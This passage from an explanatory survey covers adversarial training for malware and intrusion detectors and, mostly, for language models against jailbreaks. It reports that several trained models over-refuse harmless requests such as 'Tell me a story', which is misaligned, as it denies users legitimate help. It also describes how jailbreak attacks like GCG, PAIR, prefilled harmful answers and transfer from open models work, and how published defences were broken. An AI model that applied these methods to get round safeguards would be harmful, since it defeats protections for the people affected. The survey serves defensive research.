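In security applications, an attacker often can't make the small numerical changes that PGD makes. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that turns Windows programs into images and learns from new samples every month. They attacked it with PGD, which changes the image directly, so the changed image need not correspond to any working program. They also used MalGuise, which reroutes calls inside the program through added code that does nothing, so the malware still runs.

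The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five months and three settings for the acceptable rate of false alarms.

| Training | PGD, 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware detected without attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD, 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
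| MalGuise on old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. One version of PGD training seems to help slightly against MalGuise, but the difference is smaller than the variation between months, and other versions did no better than the standard detector. Protection also didn't extend to a larger budget of the same attack. Against a detector trained with PGD at 2/255, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time at that budget and 75.9% of the time at 8/255.

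*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) found similarly uneven protection in systems that detect network intrusions. Alatawi computed eight kinds of attack on one neural network and transferred them to 15 detection models. Adversarial training lowered the attacks' average success rate from 56% to 25%. PGD then succeeded 5% of the time, but an attack that estimates gradients from queries (ZOO) succeeded 44% of the time, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 39% of the time.

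Combining adversarial training with an ensemble lowered the average to 3%, but this is weak evidence of general robustness. The training taught the models to label altered traffic as a separate "adversarial" class. Another classifier could identify the attack used with 97% accuracy, so the attacks evidently left recognisable traces. Alatawi didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to avoid leaving such traces.

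## Does min-max training work for language models?

Min-max training makes language models harder to attack, but several versions that first looked strong did much worse when other researchers retested them. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt altered so that a model trained to refuse harmful requests answers one anyway.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can only replace a token with another one, not change it by 8/255, so PGD can't take small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A common attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacements, then tests them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000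 queries for one short suffix.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. An image budget is meant to keep the correct label the same, but a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that this leaves researchers without a narrow, shared task for comparing defences. They recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems, and mention fixed-length prefixes as one possible restriction. They also argue that the same harmful knowledge can be expressed in many ways, in reply to the view that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs.

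Finally, there is no correct label to compare the output with. Another language model, called a judge, usually decides whether an answer is harmful.

### An objective with two goals

Each safety example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, usually a refusal. A second dataset contains ordinary requests u with good answers y. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this objective, adapted from earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues:

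min over θ of E[ −log p(s | x + δ\*) + log p(h | x + δ\*) ] + E[ −log p(y | u) ]

where δ\* is the allowed alteration that makes the harmful answer h most likely. The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. Without the third term, a model could lower its loss by refusing every request.

The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of h from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, although the model was already unlikely to give that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly stop rewarding improvements beyond a threshold.

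The attacker here maximises only the second term of the loss, so a different alteration might make the refusal less likely. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't justify the gradient of the first term. The attack also targets one particular harmful answer, and the model could give a different one.

### Perturbing word embeddings

R2D2, the first method to improve robustness to several attacks, trained models on GCG suffixes, which took a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues instead developed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

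1. Compute the embeddings E(x) of a harmful request.
2. Take ten steps of δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | E(x) + δ)), keeping the change to each token's embedding within an ℓ2 budget ε.
3. Update the weights using the safety terms at E(x) + δ and the usefulness term on ordinary requests.

R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to compute one adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

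The perturbation budget was only 5–10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are 141% of it apart, so the allowed region around one token wouldn't contain the other. Any protection against changes to the actual tokens is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the min-max objective.

PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. Fine-tuning a Gemma model with a related loss but without adversarial perturbations gave no protection, so the protection depended on the perturbations. When they were included, training with one attack step worked about as well as training with ten, without the sudden collapse seen in image classifiers.

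The evidence was thin, though. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 test requests, so even an attack that failed on all of them could have a true success rate as high as 7%. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical explanation of how protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs. They studied simplified transformers that lack the usual nonlinear parts and learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Their upper bound on the error under a suffix attack falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. However, real language models are far more complicated, and the upper bound doesn't imply a lower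 bound on the error.

Adversarial training also made models refuse harmless requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked more politely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, including for harmful requests. Standard benchmarks had hidden the problem because testers ran them without the chat format that surrounds a user's message in normal use.

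### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper in the network, to its internal signals, called activations. If f computes activations from the prompt and g computes the answer from them, the attacker adds δ to the activations, and training minimises the loss of g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x)). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. They ran PGD on four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens. As in CAT, the attacker tried to produce a particular harmful answer, and training included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

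The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B. The last column is for refusal training with both embedding and latent attacks, so it doesn't show the effect of either attack alone.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

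The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2 on Llama-2.

### Newer methods and repeated tests

Later studies adopted AutoAttack's rule for images, counting a request as broken if any attack in the set succeeded. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B from three studies, one per column. Each study introduced the last method that has a result in its column. *MixAT* (2025) used different requests and attacks from the other two, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

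| Training | *MixAT* | Hu and colleagues | Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% | not tested |
| LAT | 40% | 94% | 96% |
| MixAT | under 20% | 77% | not tested |
| DAT | not tested | 36% | 47% |
| ASD | not tested | not tested | 8% |

MixAT first rephrases a harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. This moves the search to parts of the input space that small changes to the original request can't reach.

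Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that earlier methods searched hard around each training prompt but covered too few prompts. Their distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to work backwards from harmful answers to prompts likely to produce them, then applies CAT to those prompts. Raising the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered one attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Synthetic images had helped image classifiers in a similar way. Training on the generated prompts without the inner search left 88% of requests breakable, so the search still mattered.

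However, almost all of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from one attack, Inpainting, which uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training. Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT and 32% against DAT. None of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 13% of requests against CAT or 8% against DAT.

Training on a fixed refusal teaches the model how to start a refusal, but not how to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this problem with the newest method in the table. Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) has the model answer an attacked prompt, then trains it to match, at each point in that answer, the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy that is given the original request. The copy is more likely to turn back towards a refusal.

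The 8% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose the training round with the lowest success rate on the test requests, and the training had included every type of attack in the test. The method also made the models much less useful. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, the share that Llama-3 answered fell from 80% to 44%. For Qwen2.5 14B it fell from 84% to 31%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. This tradeoff resembles the one between clean and robust accuracy in image models, but it can be almost invisible in an exam score.

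Other researchers train a second language model, the attacker, to perform the inner search. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a defender trained alone became nearly perfect against fixed attacks but did poorly against new kinds. Training the attacker and defender together made the defender more robust. The results for the defender trained alone resemble those for images, where training on fixed or weak attacks gave narrow protection.

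### Why a failed text attack proves little

PGD on an image classifier follows a smooth loss and usually finds better attacks than a person could design by hand. Rando and colleagues describe text optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and people often find better attacks than programs do. A language model may therefore still be vulnerable after a GCG attack fails, just as an image classifier may be after a PGD attack with too few steps.

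DAT's measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack is implemented. Hu and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for PAIR against their Qwen model and 8% against their Llama model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a different implementation of PAIR on the released models and got 35% and 38%.

The CAT results also resemble a sign of gradient masking in image models, which is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. GCG used the CAT model's gradients and succeeded on 4% of requests, while Inpainting needed no gradients and succeeded on 88%. This doesn't prove masking, because the two attacks have no common budget and search different sets of prompts. GCG only adds a suffix, while Inpainting can rewrite the whole prompt.

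Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a defence trained on adversarial examples, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

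R2D2, CAT and LAT weren't among the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image models, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimised the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack used there. CAT and LAT do optimise attacks inside the loop, but only over small changes to embeddings or activations, and rewriting a prompt can easily cause larger changes. One of the twelve, a detector called Data Sentinel, was fine-tuned with a min-max objective, but the new attack bypassed it in every case.

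### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders can't compute gradients on a closed model, so they often rely on transfer attacks from open ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that in 2023, GCG prompts made on two open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. *JailBound* (2026) found that prompts optimised on Qwen2.5 14B now transfer least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, more to Google's Gemini models, and most to several open models.

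The lower rates may be due to better defences or to a source model that is less similar to the targets. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open models, a jailbreak prompt was more likely to transfer when it worked strongly on the source model and the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. As with images, testing with a single source model can make a target look much safer than it is. Closed models also change without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

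Many tests of open defences are transfer attacks too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, used PAIR to find prompts by attacking an undefended model, then tried them on a defended one. Such a test can miss prompts that PAIR would have found by attacking the defended model directly.

### When the judge is wrong

Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing the predicted class with the label. Checking an attack on a language model takes a judge, which may mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The measured success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, so it no longer gives a strict upper limit on robustness.

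*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on answers produced under attack. The sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. But Hu and Akhondzadeh both used StrongREJECT to score their attacks, so its false alarms affect the comparison of DAT and ASD.

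Attacks that try many prompts make these errors a much bigger problem. One such attack, Best-of-N, may make 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the attack has a 63% chance of at least one false success even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their results more convincing than an automated score alone.
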